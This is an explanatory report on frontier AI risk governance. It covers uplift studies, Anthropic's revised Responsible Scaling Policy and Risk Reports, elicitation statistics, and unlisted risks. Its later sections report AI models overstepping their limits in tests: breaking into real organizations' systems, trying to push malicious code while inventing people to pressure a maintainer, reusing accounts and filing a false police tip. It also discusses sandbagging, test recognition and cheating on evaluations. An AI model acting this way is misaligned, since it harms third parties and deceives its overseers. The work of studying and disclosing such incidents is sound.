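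In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defenses, of which making models behave well is only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, the most neglected of these defenses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already made resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. For phishing, the relevant defenses are email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

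Repeated testing helps defenders decide what to prepare for. Kapoor and colleagues plan frequent open-ended evaluations of AI agents on long, messy tasks to look for the upper limit of what they can do. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that agents produced. Kapoor's team intends to repeat the tests with better models and tools.

Some of the money for resilience comes from the AI industry. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures among the technologies it considers necessary, and promises cybersecurity help for organizations that can't afford to keep up.

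Clean indoor air would also help in a natural epidemic, so a government could justify paying for it without settling any dispute about AI. But installing it in enough buildings would take years, and a model could become dangerous sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that defenses outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society, while developers keep the profits. For pandemic risks, resilience therefore seems better as a complement to thresholds than as a replacement for them. Delaying the release of a dangerous model would give people time to build the defenses.

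### A harmful answer is not a measure of uplift

Critics have long complained that developers use the term "red-teaming" too loosely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed industry practice. They found red-teaming valuable in places, but thought that presenting it as a solution to every risk verged on "security theater".

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically that red-teaming exercises typically end as soon as the model produces something harmful, so nobody learns whether a person could have used the output. They add that the reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with conventional tools. On the chess website, a red team might coax the chatbot into suggesting strong moves in half its attempts. This would reveal a real weakness in the safeguards but almost no uplift,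 because cheats can already get better moves from a free chess program.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing people without the model, the model by itself, and people working with it. Their main measure is a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

Suppose 5 of 100 novices complete a safe practice task using conventional tools, and 20 of another 100 complete it with the model's help, which is four times the success rate. If the model alone also completes the task in 20 of 100 attempts, the novices are probably adding little, and a developer should worry about what the model could do with no skilled person involved.

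If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. With small groups, an infinite ratio could easily occur by chance. If novices have a 5 percent chance of succeeding without help, a group of 20 will have no successes more than a third of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest increase that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold one.

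Studies like that can take months, and developers release improved models much faster. The researchers suggest using ordinary benchmark scores to predict the uplift from each new version, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. They would keep red-teaming, because models that do well on standard benchmarks still fail under attack. Their criticism also applies to many of the tests that thresholds rely on, such as sets of biology questions.

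Some red-teamers now answer part of the criticism by agreeing on what counts as a violation before they start. Scale AI's testers first write down the kinds of attack they will cover and the rules for scoring. They score each request before reading the model's answer, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They then score the answer by how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, but one who receives an explanation must also write the code. The testers score whole conversations, so harmless-looking fragments that add up to a working tool count as the tool.

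The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. A working scanner for security flaws is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Oathout and colleagues also count a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask for security help are defending something.

These rules stop testers from deciding that an answer was acceptable after seeing which model gave it. This is the main advantage that Karnofsky and others claim for thresholds, applied here to single conversations instead of whole models. The rules don't supply the missing baseline, because the graders estimate what a user would still need and no comparison group attempts the task without the model. The 44 percent in Scale AI's test therefore measures how often a model gave usable help. Finding out how many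 people could have managed without that help would still require an experiment with a comparison group.

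## The case for regular risk reports without binding triggers

Karnofsky helped design if-then commitments and persuade companies to adopt them, but by February 2025 he wanted Anthropic to loosen its own. He had joined the company full-time the month before, and he later led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect as version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic now regularly publishes its assessment of the risk from its models, explains why it is continuing to build them, and sets itself public goals for better safeguards. It no longer promises to stop if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready.

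Anthropic has made several smaller revisions since. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December.

### Thresholds that trigger less

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. These measures came in numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had defined the third level, ASL-3, in detail and put it into effect for some models in May 2025. It includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and extra security for the model weights. The higher levels were still largely undefined. Version 3.0 removed the promise and the higher levels but kept the protections already in place.

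Four capability thresholds remain. For each one, Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks all leading developers would have to do to keep the risk low.

| What the models can do | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
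| Replace the rare experts that a team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Carry out sabotage, while people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive systems | Describe their abilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that they won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
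| Do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical development work, and report on it with external review | A strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor the company's own insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Only the middle column commits Anthropic to anything regardless of what its competitors do. In the third row, that commitment is to write a description. In the second and fourth rows, the recommended security would be roughly SL4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organization. SL4 means protecting the weights from thieves with the resources of a state. Anthropic used to present this level of security as a requirement for itself.

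The fourth threshold shows how demanding the remaining thresholds can be. One way to meet it is for AI to progress at twice its normal speed, probably because models are doing much of the research. If effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, two years' progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough. In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

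Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that meets this fourth threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the model is safe, and Anthropic has not yet done so for its own. Neither promise would apply in a close race that included one careless developer, the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable but wants developers to slow down.

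### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in an earlier report. If the company finds it is using such an internal model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

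Regular risk reports address a weakness in thresholds that developers check mainly before a release. METR argued in 2025 for earlier testing and more transparency, because a single test before release comes too late for some dangers. A thief could steal an unreleased model, or the model could do damage inside the company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, likewise consider the coverage of internal models a real step forward. They knew of no leading developer besides Anthropic that explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way.

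In each report, Anthropic must describe the evidence about its models' abilities, the protections in place and the risk that remains, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also review the previous report and disclose any important departures from the practices described there. If it defends a decision largely by arguing that competitors' models create the danger anyway, it must compare itself with those competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must then approve the report.

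The section on sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument, divided into eight claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend) is very unlikely across the models' behavior. It then lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The conclusion doesn't rest on a single score, so a reader who rejects one claim has to judge how well the others still support it.

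Anthropic puts its goals for future safeguards in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It promises to report whether it meets them and to avoid weakening a goal simply because it could not meet it, but missing a goal doesn't delay any model.

### Karnofsky's case against costly triggers

Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds before the matching protections were ready. Karnofsky thought doing so could badly damage the company and bring the public little benefit, since other developers would continue. He therefore describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

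This complicates the case for writing thresholds in advance, because a company that can no longer change its definition of danger may still interpret test results in its own favor. This matters most when the tests leave room for judgment. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

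Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do so in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or giving security such priority that the effect would be similar. Anthropic points out that RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, preparations therefore lost their urgency. The company could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security step by step and hope that models crossed the thresholds later than expected.

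ASL-3 had worked much better. Filters against weapons advice needed help from people across the company who had other priorities, including the engineers who ran the models and the staff who handled customers' complaints about blocked requests. The policy made the filters a declared company goal, and Karnofsky thinks this made Anthropic harder to attack than it would otherwise have been. He is less sure that the result justified the work. He also worries that focusing on a few prominent security measures, such as limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems, drew attention away from many duller improvements.

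An earlier change to the policy is some independent evidence for the worry about rigid rules. In 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The change also made compliance easier, so it fits both Karnofsky's argument and the critics' suspicions.

He adds that a company can report a finding more honestly if the finding no longer carries a heavy penalty. Under the old policy, the company constantly had to show that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the requirements. A Risk Report is only supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. He therefore did not want to keep the old promises and add reports to them.

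Finally, he thinks that people work hardest toward goals that are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a five-kilometer race, which he finishes faster when trying to beat his own record than the world record. Embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews would give staff a reason to meet the Roadmap's goals. He admits that this incentive is weaker than the threat of a halt to training, and that it is an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

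One of Anthropic's early goals, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with several months of bounty results. This is modest evidence, because Anthropic judged its own success and nobody can know whether it would have done the same work under the old policy. But the goal, unlike ASL-4, was specific enough for staff to know what to build.

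Anthropic argues that competition strengthens the case. If a careful developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Karnofsky adds that some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He had once hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm governments, but he now expects a long period in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. A company that paused during that period would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks a unilateral pause might someday be right, but he doesn't trust himself to define the circumstances in advance.

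### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Many people understood the old policy as a binding promise, and the sentence in version 2.2 reads like one, but a footnote allowed exceptions. As Williams and Freund recount, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

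Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core aim of such policies. He and METR wanted to make companies hurry to build safeguards, to try out practices that could later become law, and to spread agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal had an escape clause too. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

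The promise was conditional, as the footnote shows, but it still committed Anthropic to stop unless a competitor was passing the threshold without similar safeguards. Using the exception would also have been conspicuous. In METR's version, a developer that used it had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would have alarmed anybody, and fears that it would have taught other companies that they could drop their commitments without consequence.

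Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future protections, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The critics therefore have good reason to say that Anthropic withdrew something, even if it was less than they had thought.

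Some people no longer trust Anthropic's future promises. Karnofsky answers that the company can hardly revise its policy on a whim, since this revision took a year of difficult work. He wants people to judge each change by whether it improves the policy, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. That may be reasonable for colleagues who can follow the internal debate, but most outsiders can't. The old promise was valuable to them because they didn't have to rely on Anthropic's judgment at the time.

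### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because Anthropic would have lost a lot by pausing. They don't expect people to react the same way to a report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead.

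They worry about this less than some others do, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They say the company could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much its own models added to the risk. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly and offered something else. Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer will slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's two-week pause over Astra, six months after version 3.0, is slight evidence against his view, though a security incident also contributed to the pause.

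Karnofsky and GovAI's researchers hope that other companies will copy the reports and the Roadmap. Williams and Freund fear that companies will copy only the weaker promises, since many of them modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A company could publish a few pages with no substance every six months without violating the text of the policy. Karnofsky concedes this, but replies that outsiders can compare the reports and embarrass any company that publishes a poor one. He expects this pressure to depend on how worried the public is about AI. The arrangement is therefore least dependable when neither the company nor the public cares much about safety.

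The reports also rely heavily on Anthropic's own word. The company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. It has to arrange a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to assess the risk. Karnofsky considers outside review risky and untested. If a reviewer criticized the company unfairly, Anthropic might be unable to respond without revealing secrets, and many potential reviewers have social or financial ties to its staff. He agrees that the requirement should ideally begin earlier. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time, but the AI commentator Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

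Williams and Freund think Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They add that if competition is the reason no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. One person who replied to Karnofsky had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more disappointed that Karnofsky didn't seem to take responsibility for getting governments to act. Karnofsky says he too is sad about the lack of interest in strong regulation. He thinks the new policy at least gives lawmakers the accurate message that companies will not keep the risk low by themselves.

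### How candid the first reports were

The August report contains the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's prediction about honesty. Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The gap lasted eleven months, and the company revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left the February verdict alone. But the disclosure also shows the first report was wrong about a protection Anthropic had promised to maintain.

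Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the arguments. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR judged the support for this conclusion inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither.

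The most serious doubt about Anthropic's candor concerns how much AI was accelerating its research. The company told the public in August that the acceleration was real "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which it would be close to meeting its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less confident, with a central estimate just below 2 and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could easily have assumed that the acceleration was further below 2.

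METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Other readers will struggle to form their own view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

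Five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Karnofsky had feared that a company would resist this kind of admission if it meant stopping work, so the declaration fits his argument. It is limited evidence, though, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, which gave Anthropic another reason to be frank.

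The declaration also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic must let outsiders review the full Risk Report. That requirement applies only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded meets the threshold. Anthropic reached its decision by considering its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, and it had said a day earlier that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. The company could therefore have met its threshold for automated research without yet having a model that requires external review.

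## How tests miss capabilities that a model has

Thresholds, red-teaming and Risk Reports all depend on someone finding out what a model can do. Testers can miss an ability because their test for it doesn't bring it out, or because nobody thought to look for it.

### How many attempts a test needs

Because a language model's answers vary, one failure doesn't prove that it can't do a task. Suppose the chess website's chatbot finds a certain difficult winning move in a share p of its attempts. If the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that it fails n times in a row is:

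(1 − p)^n

If the chatbot finds the move 1 percent of the time, a tester who lets it try 100 times has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. The table gives the chance of missing rarer successes.

| How often the model succeeds | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 5% | Almost 0 |
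| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

The 5 percent entries lead to the rule of thumb that if a model fails all n attempts, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred failures with no successes are good evidence that the model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time in that test, but not that it can't do the task.

Many tests of dangerous capabilities are much smaller than this, because a single attempt may take hours of computing or weeks of a volunteer's time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran a total of 122 times across seven models. If the most-tested model had failed all 43 of its runs, its true success rate could still have been about 7 percent.

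How much a low success rate matters depends on how easily an attacker can try again after failing. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often retry immediately and can usually tell when an attempt has worked. At a success rate of 1 percent, a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success. Someone who follows a model's advice through months of laboratory work can't repeat the project a thousand times, but even a 1 percent chance of a pandemic might be unacceptable.

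The same arithmetic explains much of the appeal of learning from use. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 300 attempts will probably all fail, but a million attempts will produce about 100 successes. This helps the developer only if users attempt that particular task a million times and somebody reports a success.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts don't share a reason for failing. Testers often violate the second assumption by using the same prompt and tools for every attempt. A chatbot that has to play a board game without seeing the board might fail 300 times, then succeed once testers let it draw the board. The 300 failures would put an upper limit only on its success rate without a board.

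A model's chance of success also usually varies from task to task. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 85 hacking exercises. It solved 47 percent of them with one attempt each and 62 percent with ten. If its chance had been 47 percent on every exercise, it would have solved nearly all of them within ten attempts. GPT-4 must therefore have been fairly reliable on some exercises and almost never able to solve others, at least with the tools it had. To get it to solve those, the testers needed to change the setup.

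### What better elicitation brought out

Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade suspected that earlier testers had underrated the models' hacking ability. They used tasks from a popular benchmark of 100 hacking tasks, at about high-school level, that each require a model to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The benchmark's creators had reported that GPT-4 solved 40 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind got 29 percent with Gemini 1.0, and another team reached 72 percent with specially designed interactive tools. In December 2024, Palisade's much simpler agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95 percent.

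Some of this gap exists because the teams used different models and slightly different sets of tasks, not because of elicitation. Palisade left out fifteen exercises, mostly because they depended on unavailable internet resources. Counting these as failures lowers its score to 81 percent. The models may also have seen some answers during training. When the researchers told their agent to submit flags without doing the exercises, it got nine right, although seven of those may have been easy. Subtracting nine from Palisade's 81 successes would still leave a score of 85 percent on the exercises it included.

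The changes in one model's score are more convincing. GPT-4o solved 30 percent of the exercises with the benchmark's original setup and one attempt at each, and 50 percent with ten attempts. The researchers then gave it a full record of what it had already done, installed programs that the models had been trying to use, and told it to write down a thought before each action. With these and a few other changes, it solved 83 percent. The final score was 95 percent, after they allowed more steps and five attempts and had a stronger model, o1-preview, write a plan partway through.

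None of these techniques was new or essential. When the researchers removed either the planning step or the extra programs, the final version solved only three fewer exercises. The original setup did badly because it lacked many ordinary aids at once. Google's Project Zero, a security research team, had found something similar earlier that year when it raised the score on one of Meta's hacking tests from 5 to 100 percent by redesigning the agent.

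Palisade improved its agent over several weeks on the same exercises that it used for the final score, so the agent may have become better suited to those exercises than to hacking in general. But Palisade also left some ability unmeasured. It didn't give o1-preview ten attempts with the original setup because that would have cost too much, even though o1-preview had the best score with one attempt.

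High-school exercises are not dangerous, and current models can solve much harder ones. The result still matters because some researchers had treated low scores as evidence that language models were poor hackers. A developer that relied on such a score to conclude that its model was below a threshold might have greatly underestimated the model, even if the developer was honest.

Anthropic admitted to a gap of this kind in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and testers keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underrated its models, and it began to track such gaps. The Palisade results give some reason to doubt this, since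 repeated attempts and written reasoning were among the changes that helped GPT-4o most. But Anthropic was testing other models on other tasks, where the techniques may have mattered less.

A safety buffer is supposed to leave room for such mistakes. In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer its policy promised, because its methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It relied on past observations and rough predictions instead. This was probably reasonable for the models of 2024, but nobody had measured the buffer or the elicitation error, so the buffer couldn't be relied on to cover the error.

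More recent experiments vary how much computing a model may use during a test. Early in 2026, AISI and the testing company Irregular found that evaluators need large budgets of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. In a later AISI study, raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable the agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

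If scores keep rising with the budget, testers can report only what a model did with a given amount of money and time, not the most it can do. A threshold based on such a test should include a budget, preferably one that a realistic attacker could afford. A state could spend far more on one important target than a developer spends on each exercise, while a lone criminal probably couldn't. Developers that write a threshold in words, such as "without human help", still have to choose a budget when they design the test.

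Stronger elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. A tester with an answer key can pick out the one correct answer out of ten, but a novice following laboratory instructions may not know which of ten versions will work. Models can also score well by cheating, for instance by finding the answer in a place the designers didn't intend. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026. Testers therefore have to read what the model did instead of raising every score by a fixed amount to correct for weak elicitation.

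A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In either case the failures would share a cause, so running more attempts wouldn't help. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of conduct tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, according to the company's 2025 documentation, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

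### Dangers that nobody had listed

All of these techniques require testers to know which ability they want to bring out. Few companies have promised to look for abilities they don't already have in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company committed to a process, such as open-ended red-teaming, for finding new kinds of risk.

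No company scored more than 10 percent on it, which is the mark for barely acknowledging a subject. Amazon and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the three explained how it would look for such risks. The companies also did equally badly on whether they would use red-teamers' findings to revise their accounts of how a model could cause harm.

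The companies' overall scores were also low, from 8 to 34 percent, but they could improve their scores by copying each other's commitments. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. It would still have gained almost nothing on unknown risks, because no company had a good commitment on those to copy.

These scores measure companies' written promises, and companies can do more than they promise. Microsoft scored no higher than 10 percent on unknown risks even though its red team had spent years exploring harms that no benchmark covered. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks because they couldn't tell whether such work had continued. The scores also predate the policies that companies rewrote in 2026. They are good evidence that outsiders couldn't hold companies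 to an open-ended search in 2025, but weaker evidence that companies weren't searching.

The frameworks can also leave dangers out. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most gave little or no reason for excluding others. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for inclusion, one of which was that the risk be measurable. This makes sense for a company writing thresholds, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can test for it. But it tends to exclude harms that have only just become possible, since researchers haven't had time to develop a test.

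Cohere, which develops models for businesses, explicitly left out the risk of models copying themselves and acting autonomously. It argued that studies of these risks used immature methods and often did not explain clearly how the harm would occur. This is a reasonable objection to a particular study, but a company that waits for mature research may learn of a new danger no earlier than anyone else.

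### Old ciphers and new users

In the autumn of 2026, users of general-purpose AI models began to solve historical ciphers that had gone unsolved for decades or centuries. This ability was harmless, but it shows that people can discover a model's capabilities after its release.

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the blog post *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reported that the model had solved messages from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers. The German army had encoded them by replacing each letter with a pair of letters that gave its row and column in a secret table. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), then quoted an account of a harder case. A user, Carter Leffer, had asked Astra only to see whether it could break any of the unbroken Enigma messages on a website. The model chose the most promising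 message, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, and wrote software to simulate the Enigma machine and search for the key.

By mid-October, AI had solved most of the ciphers on a list kept by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an AI engineer, used Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours and needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Other people succeeded with Anthropic's models.

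Church thinks AI mostly contributes persistence. Historians could have solved many of these ciphers by traditional methods, but had more important things to do with the weeks it would have taken. It was users with an unusual hobby who tried AI on them. A developer might measure a model's programming skill, knowledge of languages and ability to work for a long time, and still not predict what these abilities would achieve together on a problem that few people had bothered with.

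Counting this as a failure of OpenAI's safety tests would be unfair. The old ciphers no longer protect anything, so the company had no reason to look for the ability, and its staff may already have known about it. The ability may also not have been new in September, since some earlier models might have solved a few of the ciphers if someone had prompted them patiently enough.

This discovery was unusually quick partly because the ciphers were public, a correct solution produces readable text, and the people who found one wanted everybody to know. Church could also ask Tomokiyo to verify the result. Someone who discovered that a model could help produce a weapon would have no such reason to come forward. So although the ciphers are good evidence that users will find abilities developers didn't look for, they give little reason to expect that developers will hear about the dangerous ones in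 time.

### What the test logs contained

In the same year, Anthropic and AISI discovered that models had taken unintended actions on the real internet. These episodes concern conduct more than capability, because the testers already knew the models could hack and the tests were meant to measure how well. The testers hadn't expected real people and organizations to become targets.

AISI gave its agents open internet access in the hacking challenge so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. In nine of its 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the model's actions caused real harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the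 model to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but it also went beyond the exercise in runs where the instructions were correct.

One agent left public messages that explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, as the calculation assumes they are. Even so, nine in 43 is a high rate. At that rate, ten independent runs would include at least one such action about 90 percent of the time. To find the behavior, AISI needed a person or program to watch the test as it ran, not a larger test.

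AISI's ordinary network security eventually flagged data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It has since stopped giving models such access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

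In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, which led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The prompt described the models' environment as a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected by mistake. Two of the organizations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

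Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 300 of those runs at random would have had about a 99 percent chance of missing all six. The rate was much lower than AISI's, probably more because the tests differed than because the models did. AISI's figure comes from a single difficult challenge in which the agents had open internet access by design.

Even a search of all the records can miss a capability that it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result is reassuring about incidents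 of that type, but a search for signs of internet access wouldn't reveal an unexpected ability that a model had used entirely offline.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some less serious cases that had minimal effect on the outside world. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a false witness account. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions" (report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Any model that can use a web browser can fill in a form, so no capability threshold would have prevented this.

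Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it nine days later, when Anthropic told them. The police's own system had marked the tip as spam.

| What happened | When it began | How it came to light | Time until somebody noticed |
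|---|---|---|---|
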